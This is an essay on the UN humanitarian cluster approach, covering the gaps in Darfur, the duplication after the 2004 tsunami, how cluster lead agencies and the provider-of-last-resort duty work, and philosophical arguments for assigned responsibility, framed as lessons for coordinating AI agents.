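# The UN humanitarian cluster approach: assigning lead responsibility among aid organizations, and what it suggests for AI agents

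## What went wrong in Darfur and after the 2004 tsunami?

The cluster approach is how the international aid system divides up the work in a humanitarian emergency. Aid organizations form groups, called clusters, by sector, such as health, shelter, or water and sanitation. In each cluster, one lead agency answers for the whole response in that sector as well as for its own programmes. The Inter-Agency Standing Committee (IASC), a forum of UN and non-UN humanitarian organizations, adopted the approach in 2005, soon after the responses to two very large emergencies, Darfur and the 2004 tsunami, had gone badly. Some needs went unmet (gaps) while several organizations met others at the same time (duplication), and aid workers knew both problems from earlier emergencies.

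During the war in Darfur, in western Sudan, the problem was mostly gaps in aid. After the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, when money was unusually plentiful, aid organizations more often duplicated each other's work.

People who organize AI agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps to pursue a goal) face a version of the same problem, and twenty years of evaluations of aid work may help them. The comparison is limited because aid organizations in 2004 knew only part of what the others were doing and had budgets and reputations to protect. Their failures therefore don't clearly show how informed and wholly beneficent actors would have done.

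### Many organizations, none in command

Local people do most of the rescuing in a disaster. After the tsunami they did practically all of the immediate life-saving, according to the *Joint evaluation of the international response to the Indian Ocean tsunami* (Telford, Cosgrave and Houghton, 2006). International organizations add to that effort, and they vary widely. Each UN agency has its own mandate and budget. UNICEF works for children, the World Food Programme delivers food, the World Health Organization deals with health, and UNHCR protects refugees. Non-governmental organizations (NGOs) range from Oxfam and World Vision to the charities that tourists set up in Sri Lanka after the tsunami. The Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement had 183 national societies at the time, some with no experience of working abroad. The International Organization for Migration (IOM) was outside the UN. Donors,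 chiefly rich governments but also the general public, pay for most of this. The host government has legal authority within its territory and can keep an agency out, but it can't easily make one take on a particular job.

The UN Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA) is meant to coordinate humanitarian responses. Its head, the Emergency Relief Coordinator, is the UN's most senior humanitarian official and chairs the IASC, which brings together the UN agencies, IOM, the Red Cross and Red Crescent, and three consortia of NGOs. Within a country in crisis, a Humanitarian Coordinator leads the response.

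None of these people could give orders to another organization. The IASC worked by consensus and its decisions were not binding, which had limited its authority, according to *Humanitarian Response Review* (Adinolfi, Bassiouni and colleagues, 2005), the study from which much of the later reform came. Telford and colleagues similarly describe the UN's role in the field as coordination without direct authority over the other actors. Any authority a coordinator had came from force of personality, or from other organizations needing something the UN could provide, such as a seat on a plane or security advice.

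### A duty that everybody shared

The lack of command mattered most for internally displaced people, who have fled their homes without crossing a border. UNHCR has a mandate to protect refugees, who have crossed one, but no agency had a matching mandate for the internally displaced.

Before 2005, aid agencies assisted displaced people under the "collaborative approach". Guidance from the Inter-Agency Standing Committee (IASC) in September 2004 made the Emergency Relief Coordinator, in consultation with the IASC, responsible for seeing that each country had satisfactory mechanisms for assisting and protecting them. But the Coordinator runs no camps. The IASC's *Lessons learned from the Darfur Crisis* (2004) pointed out that, in practice, the agencies working on the ground had to share the responsibility. No agency held enough of it for a neglected camp to count as that agency's own failure.

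Adinolfi and colleagues found that the approach relied on goodwill and consensus, and depended too often on the authority and skills of the individual Humanitarian Coordinator. They wanted a more explicit model in which a designated organization would be accountable for each sector.

Naming a lead agency did not by itself fix coordination in Liberia. UNHCR at first directed the relief effort for displaced people there. In March 2004 the aid agencies switched to a more collaborative arrangement, mainly because UNHCR lacked the resources to coordinate the work alone, according to an article in Forced Migration Review. OCHA took over coordination. Joel Charny's *New approach needed to internal displacement*, in the same journal, recounts that OCHA withdrew after fierce battles between agencies and left UNHCR and the UN mission to work out how displaced people would get home.

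### Darfur: camps without a lead

In 2003, war broke out in Darfur between rebels and the Sudanese government, with its allied militias, and drove huge numbers of people off the land. The estimated number of people directly affected by the conflict rose from 2.02 million to 2.40 million in the last quarter of 2004, according to OCHA's *Inter-agency evaluation of the humanitarian response to the Darfur crisis* (2005).

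In August 2004 the Emergency Relief Coordinator and the IASC agencies commissioned a real-time evaluation, in which outsiders study an operation while it is under way so that managers can correct it. The evaluators visited Sudan briefly in September and for a month in January and February 2005. Between the visits, they wrote preliminary observations for the heads of the IASC organizations, who met in Geneva on 9 December 2004.

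Their paper for the Inter-Agency Standing Committee begins with the delay in responding to Darfur. Some agencies had internal warnings of the crisis in the first half of 2003, and it was obvious by the end of that year, but a comprehensive response did not begin until well into 2004. The evaluators concluded that poor early warning alone could not explain the delay.

They found that the collaborative approach had worked in many sectors but had gone badly in protection (keeping civilians safe from violence and abuse), camp management and some forms of assistance. A camp for tens of thousands of people needs a manager who makes sure the latrines work, notices which families have no shelter and hears complaints. Aid agencies had long known this, yet only a handful of Darfur's camps had a recognized lead. Expertise was also scarce. Without a consistent approach to running camps, agencies also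 failed to draw on the displaced people, who could have managed facilities and helped keep one another safe. The unclear arrangements for camp management allowed the Sudanese government to strike a side deal with IOM to monitor people's return to their homes. Charny objects that IOM had neither the mandate nor the experience for this job.

The heads of the UN agencies in Sudan produced no protection strategy until November 2004. The evaluators thought this was mainly because the agencies had no common idea of what protection required and too few trained specialists to lead the work. The strategy grew out of what individual agencies were already doing. It listed useful activities under five headings but did not make clear which came first or who would do them. Efforts against sexual violence were weak, and OCHA reported in early 2005 that women were still suffering it near the camps.

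The evaluators attributed the gaps in these sectors to doubts about whether agencies' mandates applied, a shortage of money and capacity, and "selectivity", meaning that UN agencies and NGOs chose the activities they were willing or able to take on. The system had no way to cover the work that nobody chose. So the evaluators asked the IASC for a "default mechanism", a rule for deciding which agency should fill a critical gap when the agencies in the country had failed to settle it themselves. They also wanted protection and camp management to have a formal "home" in one or more UN agencies.

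The response was also slow for other reasons, some unrelated to who was in charge. Maurice Herson, who had carried out real-time evaluations in Darfur and Chad, lists several in the Humanitarian Practice Network's *Real-time evaluations in Darfur*. Iraq held the world's attention. The UN feared upsetting peace talks between Sudan's north and south. The government restricted the movement of people and goods, rebel territory was hard to enter, and Darfur is far from Khartoum. In the final evaluation, *Inter-agency Real-time Evaluation of the Humanitarian Response to the Darfur Crisis*, Broughton, Maguire and David-Toweh (2006) called the response delayed and inadequate, and found that nearly all agencies had been unable to mobilize the capacity the crisis required. They thought more consistent and coordinated leadership of each sector would have met people's needs better, even under such constraints.

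The unevenness across sectors supports them. Distance and government obstruction would have held back every kind of aid, but the evaluators found problems in the sectors that no agency had been assigned to lead. This evidence is not conclusive, because protection is hard in any war, since unarmed aid workers cannot stop a militia. The shortage of trained camp managers may itself have resulted from the missing assignment, because an agency has little reason to train people for work it isn't responsible for.

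### The tsunami: too many helpers

The tsunami of 26 December 2004 killed more than 227,000 people around the Indian Ocean and displaced about 1.7 million. International donors pledged or gave $13.5 billion according to Telford and colleagues, and over $14 billion according to the Tsunami Evaluation Coalition's *Coordination of international humanitarian assistance in tsunami-affected countries* (2006). That was more than $7,100 per affected person, compared with about $3 actually spent per person affected by the Bangladesh floods that year.

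The coalition of more than 40 agencies sent evaluators to Indonesia, Sri Lanka and the Maldives in the autumn of 2005, where they consulted over 350 people. Within a month of the disaster, more than 300 agencies and 17 military forces were working in Aceh, the Indonesian province closest to the earthquake. Aid workers in Banda Aceh were holding an average of 72 coordination meetings a week. The evaluators remark that this would be the best-coordinated disaster response in history if coordination were measured by the number of meetings.

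After the 2004 tsunami, agencies with money to spend competed for people to spend it on, whom the Tsunami Evaluation Coalition's evaluators call "client" populations. Some international NGOs withheld what they knew about a community to keep an advantage over rivals, then used coordination meetings to announce that they had claimed the area. Many also promised work outside their competence and had to withdraw the promises some months later. The evaluators don't count the NGOs that behaved like this, and they say many of their findings rest on agreement among interviewees or on their own experience. The practice is therefore well attested, but its extent is unknown.

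Agencies favoured projects that donors could see, above all new houses and boats. They did less to help people earn a living again, often overlooked women's particular needs, and neglected people in temporary dwellings until their situation had become a crisis of its own. Families who took in displaced relatives and neighbours housed most of Aceh's displaced people for the first six months but got little help. Twenty-two medical NGOs were working in one part of Aceh's west coast, while other stretches of that coast had waited more than a week for any aid. Still, Telford and colleagues found far more reports of overlaps than of gaps, and thought the volume of assistance had eventually filled most gaps.

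The UN's coordinator in Jakarta proposed making one agency responsible for all sectors within each area, alongside lead agencies for particular sectors. The agencies did not adopt the proposal, and the coalition's evaluators say one consequence was that some areas were covered better than others.

### Sri Lanka's boats

The best-documented case of duplication concerns fishing boats. The tsunami destroyed or disabled 54 per cent of Sri Lanka's fleet, by government estimates. Boats were attractive gifts because they were cheap by the standards of the tsunami response, photographed well, and put families back to work. In June 2005 the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the fisheries ministry warned that if every donor kept its promises, the coast would have over 2,000 more traditional craft and 2,200 more fibreglass boats than before the disaster, when the fleet was already too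 large for the fish stocks.

Six months later the FAO had fuller figures, which Leonard (2005) reported in *Tsunami boats dilemma*, a Sri Lankan newspaper article. The last column below is replacements plus outstanding pledges, minus losses.

| Type of boat | Destroyed | Replaced by December 2005 | Further pledges | Balance if donors kept all pledges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fibreglass boats | 4,480 | 4,321 | 2,264 | +2,105 |
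| Traditional craft | 11,150 | 8,636 | 3,037 | +523 |
| One-day boats | 276 | 29 | 364 | +117 |
| Beach-seine craft (for netting from the shore) | 819 | 204 | 354 | −261 |
| Multi-day boats | 187 | 0 | 175 | −12 |

Across the country, replacements had not yet exceeded losses, but some districts had surpluses. In Jaffna, replacements already exceeded losses by 857 fibreglass boats, with another 194 on the way, while many fishermen elsewhere who had lost a boat still had none. According to the repair figures, boatyards and NGOs had repaired 4,258 fibreglass boats, although the tsunami had damaged only 3,211. Either some boats were repaired twice, agencies repaired boats the tsunami had not damaged, or the count is wrong.

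Meanwhile, nobody had replaced any of the large multi-day boats, which fish the deeper waters where stocks were healthy. These boats had brought in a third of the country's catch. By December 2006, fewer than 30 per cent of the 187 large boats were back, while small boats lay unused on some beaches, according to a report on ReliefWeb, OCHA's news service.

Having a named lead did not solve the problem in Sri Lanka, where the FAO was already the UN's lead agency for rebuilding fisheries. The FAO ran a joint coordination mechanism with the ministry and knew by June where the surplus would appear, but it could only publish this information and urge NGOs to attend the meetings. Some organizations listened, and the British Red Cross and the Sri Lankan NGO Sewa Lanka cut their boat programmes drastically. Between June and December, the projected surplus of fibreglass boats hardly changed, while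 that of traditional craft fell from over 2,000 to about 500, though the warning may not have been the reason.

### Four causes

Behind the failures in Sudan and around the Indian Ocean lay missing information, missing capacity, competing interests and unassigned duties, usually in some combination.

Lack of information explains much of the waste after the tsunami. In the first three weeks, 17 separate assessment teams reportedly reached Aceh, and with a few exceptions the Red Cross and the NGOs did not share their assessments widely. No affected country had a single reliable register of survivors during the emergency phase. Telford and colleagues compare counts of displaced people living with host families in Aceh in late 2005 that range from about 39,000 to about 294,000. Lack of information explains little of what went wrong in Darfur, because some agencies had the warnings a year before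 they acted on any scale.

Agencies lacked capacity in both places, and money could not quickly fix the shortage. Evaluators told the Inter-Agency Standing Committee that managers were generally unwilling to release experienced staff to Darfur, even those on rosters for such emergencies. In Aceh, a group of 25 agencies and donors had committed to building 50,000 houses, but more than a year after the tsunami they had started about 500.

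Competing interests did the most harm where funds were plentiful. An NGO with its own money did not need the UN's flights or common services, so the coordinators lost the little leverage they usually had. Competing interests also caused some of the gaps in information. A better database will not help much if an NGO withholds what it knows about a village to keep the village as its own area of work.

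Some jobs were also left without anyone responsible for them, most clearly camp management in Darfur. After the tsunami, seventeen military forces arrived with ships and helicopters, but the Tsunami Evaluation Coalition found that no humanitarian organization took on the job of giving them a coherent account of what the affected countries needed. No one seems to have had a reason to prevent this, and hundreds of agencies had some of the information.

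If the organizations had shared all their information and had not pursued their own interests, they would not have competed over villages or counted the same families six times. They might still have run out of staff, and each might still have assumed that another organization was briefing the navies.

### The Humanitarian Response Review

Early in 2005 Jan Egeland, then Emergency Relief Coordinator, commissioned four consultants to assess what the aid system could and could not do. Costanza Adinolfi, who led the team, had run the European Commission's humanitarian aid department. David Bassiouni, a long-serving UN official, had been the system's first Humanitarian Coordinator, in Somalia. Halvor Fossum Lauritzsen came from the Norwegian Red Cross, and Howard Roy Williams had headed the US government's office for foreign disaster assistance. They worked from February to June, using questionnaires,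 interviews, seminars and existing evaluations, and published their report in August.

Adinolfi and colleagues looked only at the international response, and only at roughly the first 18 months of a crisis. They acknowledged that their coverage of NGOs and of the Red Cross and Red Crescent was incomplete, and they heard from disaster victims only through other people's evaluations. They had spent their careers in the aid system and relied largely on what its organizations reported about themselves, which makes the severity of their findings more striking.

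The biggest gap the reviewers found was in preparedness. There were too few trained managers and staff, and several sectors had too little capacity. In water and sanitation, organizations' actual capacity clearly differed from what they had declared. Protection was weak. Almost every recent operation had exposed weakness in camp management, and the reviewers traced this to the lack of a clear sense of ownership, which left NGOs responsible for things beyond their competence. There were also gaps in shelter, and in food aid, nutrition and livelihoods, which depended on a small number of operators. Many of these gaps were old and well known.

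Many of the review's 36 main recommendations concern money and people. Donors should devote 5 to 10 per cent of their annual funding to preparedness and enlarge the UN's central emergency fund to between $350 million and $500 million. The IASC should train Humanitarian Coordinators and select them in advance, and its members should agree to make its decisions binding in certain predefined situations. The IASC should also assign lead organizations responsibility for whole sectors, "especially in relation to IDP [internally displaced person] protection and care", and develop a cluster approach in all priority sectors.

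The dates suggest that the reform was a response to Darfur at least as much as to the tsunami, which got far more attention. The evaluators' request for a default mechanism, and for a formal home for protection and camp management, went to the heads of the IASC organizations on 3 December 2004, more than three weeks before the tsunami. The review's recommendation on lead organizations also singles out displaced people, whose care had been the weak point in Sudan. The Tsunami Evaluation Coalition itself thought that the tsunami had added little that was substantially new to the debate on coordination and had mainly exposed existing faults more starkly. This evidence doesn't settle what moved the members of the IASC, and the tsunami probably made reform harder to put off because so much of the world had watched the disaster and paid for the response. But the review proposed to settle in advance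 who would answer for the work that nobody had picked up in Darfur. It did not propose to give lead organizations the power to tell donors to stop, which they would need to deal with a surplus of boats.

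## What does the cluster approach assign, and to whom?

The cluster approach makes one organization in each sector responsible for noticing which needs are going unmet and finding someone to meet them. Nobody had this job in most of Darfur's camps. If the lead organization finds no one, it may have to meet the needs itself. The role gives it no power to command the other organizations.

### Adoption, July to December 2005

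On 12 July 2005, before the review he had commissioned was final, Jan Egeland told the IASC's working group that the humanitarian system urgently needed an upgrade. Nine groups, one per sector, spent the summer working out what a lead agency would be accountable for and which agency to recommend. They wrote about 250 pages, which OCHA condensed into the IASC's *Synthesis Report on Cluster Working Groups* (2005). On 12 September the heads of the IASC organizations met in New York, agreed to create nine clusters, and promised to review the results after two years.

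The original proposal made a sector a cluster only if it had clear shortcomings in capacity and inadequate coordination, as OCHA restated in the IASC's *Action Plan for Implementing Humanitarian Reform* in December 2005. It left out food aid, agriculture, education and refugees because each already had an agency in charge.

NGOs complained that the UN had made the important choices before consulting them. Three weeks after the New York meeting, the International Council of Voluntary Agencies (ICVA), one of the three NGO consortia on the IASC, made their case in its newsletter, in *What Is All This “Cluster” Talk?* (2005). ICVA wrote that the "pie had been cut up by the UN" and that everyone else could either take a slice or watch. According to ICVA, Egeland had told the IASC that clusters would come first and that other proposals, such as better Humanitarian Coordinators, would have to wait.

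ICVA was a party to the dispute, but the official record supports its main point. UN agencies ran the summer's working groups, and all nine recommendations went to UN bodies. In its draft statement of the outcome, the IASC (2005) described the commitments as primarily those of UN entities, while the non-UN organizations only "noted" who would lead what. *Cluster Approach Evaluation* (Stoddard, Harmer and colleagues, 2007), an independent study based on more than 400 interviews, found that the two sides still disagreed about this two years later.

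It is less clear whom Egeland could have asked instead. Some NGOs, including Oxfam and Médecins Sans Frontières, sat on the working groups, but no NGO could speak for the rest. ICVA itself stressed that NGOs are voluntary and often highly decentralized, and one large NGO family had refused to take part in Egeland's review. NGO staff in the field were also more supportive of the reform than their representatives in Geneva. OCHA sent missions to the Democratic Republic of Congo, Uganda and Liberia that November, and reported that NGOs in all three countries supported it as a way to make UN agencies accountable. But OCHA was promoting the reform, so its report deserves some caution.

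The September agreement also left three clusters (protection, emergency shelter, and camp coordination) without a lead after natural disasters, because UNHCR had agreed to lead them only for people displaced by conflict. The following month a huge earthquake hit Pakistan. According to OCHA, nine clusters were at work there within 24 hours, although nobody had yet written guidance for them. IOM stepped in to lead on shelter. At an IASC (2005) meeting that October, the official who reported for the shelter group still listed the missing lead for natural disasters as a constraint. By December IOM had taken on camp coordination after natural disasters, and the Red Cross federation had taken on shelter on its own terms.

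The rule that only troubled sectors needed clusters did not last. Country teams in Congo and Liberia told OCHA's missions that they wanted the approach in every sector, because a response with leads in only some sectors would not be coherent. Uganda's team wanted it in just four areas. In March 2006, the IASC's *Questions and Answers on the Cluster Approach* (2006) still defined a cluster as a group working where there were known gaps. That November, the IASC's *Guidance Note on Using the Cluster Approach to Strengthen Humanitarian Response* (2006) defined a cluster as essentially any sectoral group and set the aim of a clear lead for all the key sectors.

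### Who leads what

The nine clusters later became eleven, with the addition of one for education and one shared by food and agriculture. The table compares the cluster leads in December 2005, taken from the IASC's guidance note, with those in place before the 2025 reform, taken mostly from the Global Food Security Cluster's *The Global Clusters*. Mergers have since reduced the number of clusters to eight.

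| Cluster | Lead in December 2005 | Lead before the 2025 reform |
|---|---|---|
| Health | World Health Organization | World Health Organization |
| Nutrition | UNICEF | UNICEF |
| Water, sanitation and hygiene | UNICEF | UNICEF |
| Emergency shelter | UNHCR in conflicts; Red Cross federation as "convener" in disasters | Unchanged |
| Camp coordination and management | UNHCR in conflicts; IOM in disasters | Unchanged |
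| Protection | UNHCR for people displaced by conflict; otherwise UNHCR, UNICEF or the UN human rights office | Unchanged |
| Early recovery (restoring services and livelihoods) | UN Development Programme | UN Development Programme |
| Logistics | World Food Programme | World Food Programme |
| Emergency telecommunications | OCHA, UNICEF and World Food Programme | World Food Programme |
| Education | No cluster; UNICEF led the sector | UNICEF and Save the Children |
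| Food security | No cluster; World Food Programme led on food, FAO on agriculture | FAO and World Food Programme |

These are global assignments. A global lead writes standards, trains people, keeps lists of staff who can deploy at short notice, and stockpiles supplies. The lead in a particular country should ideally be the same agency but need not be. In the approach's first two years, UNICEF led the shelter cluster in Congo, and the UN's housing agency led it in Mozambique.

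The Red Cross federation is an exception among the lead organizations. It agreed to bring organizations together on shelter after disasters, map their capacity and lead a coordinated response, but it insisted on the title "convener". In a memorandum with OCHA, it refused any open-ended obligation. It is not the provider of last resort and is not accountable to any part of the UN, though it promised to do its utmost within its means. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which works mainly in wars, stayed out of the cluster approach and coordinates with the UN separately.

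In 2005 UNHCR reserved the right to step aside from protecting people displaced within their own country wherever the work might undermine the right to asylum, and to propose another agency for the job. Governments sometimes turn refugees away on the grounds that they would be safe enough in their own country, and the presence of a UN agency protecting people there could strengthen that argument. Clusters do not cover refugees, for whom UNHCR runs a separate system.

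Protection after disasters is the least settled of these assignments. The 2006 guidance has three agencies agree, after a disaster has happened, which of them will lead, under the Humanitarian Coordinator's leadership. This makes one official responsible for getting a decision, but reaching it still takes time when the response is most urgent.

### What a lead may do

The lead agency employs a coordinator to run the cluster day to day. UNHCR's *Cluster Approach* (2025), an entry in the agency's emergency handbook, lists six core functions. A cluster supports the delivery of aid by giving organizations a place to agree on methods and remove duplication. It informs the Humanitarian Coordinator's decisions by assessing needs and gaps, and it plans the sector's response, including the money required. It also advocates for affected people and for its members, and monitors results. Where it has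 the resources, it prepares for the next emergency and builds local capacity.

Most of this depends on a tool that aid workers call a "3W", for "Who's doing What Where". In its simplest form it is a table with a row for each activity, giving the organization and the place. A coordinator can sort it by district and see six organizations drilling wells in one and none in the next. The district with none may already have good wells, so some clusters have overlaid a map of aid on a map of needs. 3Ws are older than the clusters, but Stoddard and colleagues found that many new clusters began by producing or updating one.

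ICVA doubted that such inventories would be much use. It pointed out that a new shelter NGO could form one day, set out the next and be building houses the day after, so any list of capacity could be out of date within 72 hours. This objection applies more strongly to the worldwide inventories that UN agencies were compiling in 2005 than to a map of one district, which a coordinator can correct at each meeting.

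Besides convening and mapping, the lead can promote technical standards and try to persuade organizations to move. It also has some influence over money, because it presses donors to fund the cluster's priorities and represents the members when the Humanitarian Coordinator decides what matters most, which gives NGOs that hope for a share of jointly raised funds a reason to listen to it.

OCHA's synthesis of the summer's work states that a cluster lead "does not have the authority to direct or supervise other agencies". Members answer to the lead only if they have made a specific commitment to do so, and each decides how far to take part. UNHCR's handbook sets out minimum commitments for members, such as sharing information and engaging consistently, but describes them as "not prescriptive".

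The reason was partly political. According to UNHCR's *Discussions and Outcomes of the IASC Meetings in New York* (2005), the non-UN organizations wanted their autonomy respected within the common effort, and everyone at the September meeting worried about bureaucracy. NGOs would probably have refused to join a cluster whose lead had power over them. The host government also keeps its authority. If it runs the whole response in a sector, the lead agency organizes only the international part.

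### Who answers to whom

The lead agency answers to the Humanitarian Coordinator, who answers to the Emergency Relief Coordinator. In practice, this accountability falls to the head of the lead agency's country office, who answers to the Humanitarian Coordinator for the sector and to headquarters for the agency's own programmes. The global clusters advise and support a country's clusters, which do not report to them.

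Under the IASC guidance note, a sector's lead is accountable for ensuring, as far as possible, that the sector has adequate coordination, preparedness and planning, but not for how every organization in it performs. If others think a lead is failing, the Humanitarian Coordinator is supposed to talk to the agency and can then propose a replacement. Difficult cases can go to the Emergency Relief Coordinator and the heads of the IASC organizations.

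By late 2007, Stoddard and colleagues had found very little evidence that this chain worked. Country directors' job descriptions did not mention any duty to the Humanitarian Coordinator. The Coordinator had no mechanism for judging a sector's performance and had not shown that they could replace a poor lead. The World Food Programme had at least begun to write cluster duties into its logistics officers' terms of reference. So accountability in those years mainly meant that the Humanitarian Coordinator knew whom to ask, which was still more than the old collaborative approach had offered.

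### The provider of last resort

The lead's most demanding duty is to act as the provider of last resort when persuasion fails. The IASC stated this duty without conditions in September 2005, but by November 2006 it depended on access, security, and funding. The shelter group had already asked in the summer of 2005 for the duty to depend on extra money.

The IASC's *Operational Guidance on the Concept of ‘Provider of Last Resort’* (June 2008) describes this duty most fully. Where necessary, and subject to the three conditions, the lead "must be ready to ensure the provision of services required to fill critical gaps". It must first call on all relevant organizations to fill the gap, and if they don't, it may have to do so itself. If there isn't enough money, the lead doesn't have to do the work, but it must keep looking for funds with the Humanitarian Coordinator and donors. If fighting or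 a blocked road prevents delivery, it must keep pressing for access and explain why aid is not arriving.

Each condition is reasonable, because no agency can drive water trucks through a battle or hire them without money. But together they exclude many of the reasons needs go unmet in a war. The full duty applies only when aid workers can reach a place safely and someone will pay, but no organization has chosen to go. Agencies' selectivity had left some gaps of this kind in Darfur. The IASC regarded the duty as critical to the approach, but by late 2007 Stoddard and colleagues had not found an agency carrying it out.

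The duty to act as provider of last resort is hard to apply to the protection and camp coordination clusters because they cut across several kinds of work. The IASC's planners conceded in December 2005 that no single agency could be the last resort for all of it. Under the 2008 guidance, the lead agency for the sector concerned is therefore responsible for such gaps. If the latrines in a camp fail, the duty falls on UNICEF, as lead for water and sanitation, even though another agency coordinates the camp.

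### Opening and closing clusters

The Logistics Cluster's *Cluster Approach* describes how clusters are set up. The Humanitarian Coordinator and the lead agencies ask the national authorities what coordination already exists. The Humanitarian Coordinator then consults the Humanitarian Country Team, a forum of UN agencies and NGOs, about which clusters the country needs and which organizations have the staff and presence to lead them. The proposal goes to the Emergency Relief Coordinator, who has 24 hours to put it to the heads of the IASC organizations for approval. Clusters are supposed to be temporary. As the government recovers its capacity, the Humanitarian Coordinator works with the country team to adapt the arrangements, and clusters hand their work over to national and local bodies.

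This procedure reflects a second round of reform, the Transformative Agenda, which the heads of the IASC organizations adopted in December 2011. According to the IASC (2012), they adopted it because they saw weaknesses in leadership and coordination and wanted to apply the lessons of the previous two years.

One change made the opening of clusters less automatic. In some sudden disasters before 2008, agencies opened as many as eleven clusters without asking whether each was necessary, which left the response without clear priorities. Since 2011, Humanitarian Coordinators have been supposed to recommend a cluster only where national capacity cannot cope, and to plan for its closure as soon as possible after it opens.

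The Transformative Agenda also called for dedicated, trained coordinators in every cluster, with more attention to collecting and analysing data. In the early years, many coordinators had run clusters on top of their ordinary jobs, and most people Stoddard and colleagues interviewed thought a full-time coordinator was crucial.

The IASC created a category called "Level 3", with special rules for the largest emergencies. Its *Reference Module for Cluster Coordination at the Country Level* (2012) appeared alongside papers on "empowered leadership" and on a common cycle for planning and managing the response. A system-wide "scale-up" replaced Level 3 in 2018. According to UNHCR, the Humanitarian Coordinator in such an emergency seeks consensus in the country team but has authority to finalize proposals. This gives the coordinator more say over joint plans, but it does not give anyone the power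 to send an NGO to a particular village.

### A district without clean water

In an invented example, fighting has driven 30,000 people into a remote district of a country where UNICEF leads the water, sanitation and hygiene cluster. A health worker reports a rise in diarrhoea, and the cluster coordinator arranges an assessment. It shows that each person is getting 5 litres of clean water a day, while the cluster's agreed minimum is 15. The district therefore needs 450,000 litres a day and has 150,000.

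A cluster coordinator sees on the map that no organization is supplying water in one district, while six are drilling wells in the next. At the cluster's next meeting, she reports that the district is short 300,000 litres a day and asks for help. A truck can deliver 10,000 litres three times a day, so she needs ten trucks. One NGO agrees to send four. The others decline, some because their donors have paid for work elsewhere and one without giving a reason. She can try to persuade them, but she cannot order them to send trucks.

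With four trucks running, people get 9 litres a day. The coordinator looks for new partners and finds none, so UNICEF's country head tells the Humanitarian Coordinator that a critical gap remains. This step can cause an argument. Stoddard and colleagues found in 2007 that the system had no criteria for how severe a need had to be to trigger the last-resort duty, and no procedure for deciding whether it applied.

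Suppose everyone agrees that it does. Six more trucks at $300 a day each would cost $162,000 for 90 days. If the road is open and safe and a donor provides the money, UNICEF has to make sure the water arrives, whether it runs the trucks itself or pays a contractor.

If no donor comes forward, UNICEF does not have to hire the trucks, but it must keep asking for the money. The guidance does not settle whether money UNICEF has already raised for its own programmes elsewhere in the country counts as available. If shelling closes the road before the trucks are hired, UNICEF and the Humanitarian Coordinator must press the armed groups for access and tell donors and the other agencies what is blocking the aid. In either case, UNICEF may have met all its obligations while people in the district are still short of water.

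## Why would informed, well-meaning organizations need assigned roles?

Organizations that know the facts and want only to help can still leave gaps and duplicate each other's work, because the best thing for each to do depends on what the others do. When several could do a job equally well, knowledge and good will don't settle which of them should do it, but an assigned role does. This argument covers only the difficulties that aid organizations would still have had with full information and unselfish motives. Most of it comes from two philosophical works of the 1980s, neither of which is about aid agencies.

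### Shares of a general duty

Most people think they owe more to their own children, patients or fellow citizens than to strangers. Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, argues that these special duties are general duties, which everyone has toward everyone, divided among particular people because the work goes better that way. He calls this the "assigned responsibility" model.

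Goodin's main example is a beach where hundreds of people are watching a swimmer drown. None of them is closer than the rest, swims better or is related to the swimmer. All have a duty to help, but if they all plunge in, they will get in each other's way and several people may drown. If the beach has a lifeguard, the general duty becomes her special duty and the others should normally keep clear. She may have got the job because she swims well, but she is responsible because she was appointed, so an equally strong swimmer nearby doesn't share her responsibility. In a later talk, Goodin defended a general duty to let other people do their duty, which is roughly what the crowd owes the drowning swimmer.

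Dividing a task can help because it lets people specialize. It can also help because some information is useful only if one person holds most of it, and nobody can do that for every case at once. Hospital patients do better with one doctor each than with an equal slice of every doctor's time, even though some doctors are better than others. Likewise, a camp would be better off with any one of ten agencies responsible for its latrines than with each agency taking a tenth of the responsibility.

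Since a special duty gets all its moral force from the general one, it can be revised. If the lifeguard is incompetent, the community should appoint someone else, though Goodin thinks it should not do this during a rescue unless the incompetence is gross. Assignees also need the means to do the job. Where a state has far more people to care for than resources to care for them, he concludes that the allocation is wrong and should be redone. The same reasoning applies to a cluster lead excused from its last-resort duty because no donor will pay. The agency may be blameless, but the people who gave it the job have not made sure it has the means to do it.

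Some philosophers reject this account of special duties. Seglow (2010) describes duties that rest on the relationship itself, and it does seem odd to say that a mother looks after her child because society finds the arrangement efficient. The objection is weaker for an agency new to a district than for a local organization that has been there for decades.

### People on nobody's list

Goodin applies the model to refugees and stateless people, who have no state protecting them. He argues that a state may favour its own citizens only on the presumption that everyone else has a state to do the same for them. If someone has no protector, or has one that is unwilling or unable to act, that person becomes the "residual responsibility" of all states. He compares such a person to a hospital patient who is missing from every doctor's list because of a clerical error, and who is therefore the responsibility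 of all the doctors.

Displaced people in Darfur were in this position in two ways. Their own government had helped to drive them out, and no particular aid agency had been assigned to them. The agencies shared responsibility for them, much as Goodin's model prescribes for the forgotten patient, and this worked badly.

He sees the weakness himself. The residual duty to give the refugee a home is "imperfect" because it falls on states collectively, not on any particular state. Each state can therefore suppose that another will act, just as each doctor can suppose that a colleague has already looked in on the patient. In a footnote, he writes that if everyone at the seashore wants to bathe without watching for drowning swimmers, they have a duty to appoint a lifeguard. By the same reasoning, agencies that want to keep to their own mandates should first make sure that somebody covers what the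 mandates leave out. The IASC did roughly this in 2005.

The cluster approach differs from Goodin's scheme in what happens when an assignee fails. Under Goodin's, the duty returns to everyone. He worries that appointing a lifeguard may excuse the onlookers too easily, so that they stand and watch while she botches the rescue. He therefore wants back-up responsibilities, which settle whose job it is when the first person fails for whatever reason, and he thinks people should meet them largely by pressing their community to act as a whole. In a cluster, a gap that the members leave unfilled passes to the one lead, which avoids a crowd of onlookers. But no agency is assigned to take over if the lead fails, unless the Humanitarian Coordinator goes through the process of proposing a new lead.

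### When everyone does their best

Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, proved that a group can fail to achieve the best outcome open to it even though each member does the best he or she can. He was criticizing act-utilitarianism, the theory that each person should do whichever available act has the best consequences in the circumstances, including what other people do.

His example has two agents, Whiff and Poof, who can each push a button or leave it alone. Neither can influence the other. The numbers give the value of each outcome for the whole world, so the two agents have no conflict of interest.

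| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff does not push | 0 | 6 |

Suppose neither Whiff nor Poof pushes, which gives a value of 6. Neither can improve on this alone, because the value would drop to 0 if only one of them pushed. Each has done the best he could given what the other did, but the result is 4 units below the best outcome, which they would have reached if both had pushed. In that case, too, each would have done the best he could given the other's choice. So the best outcome is possible when everyone follows the theory, but it isn't guaranteed.

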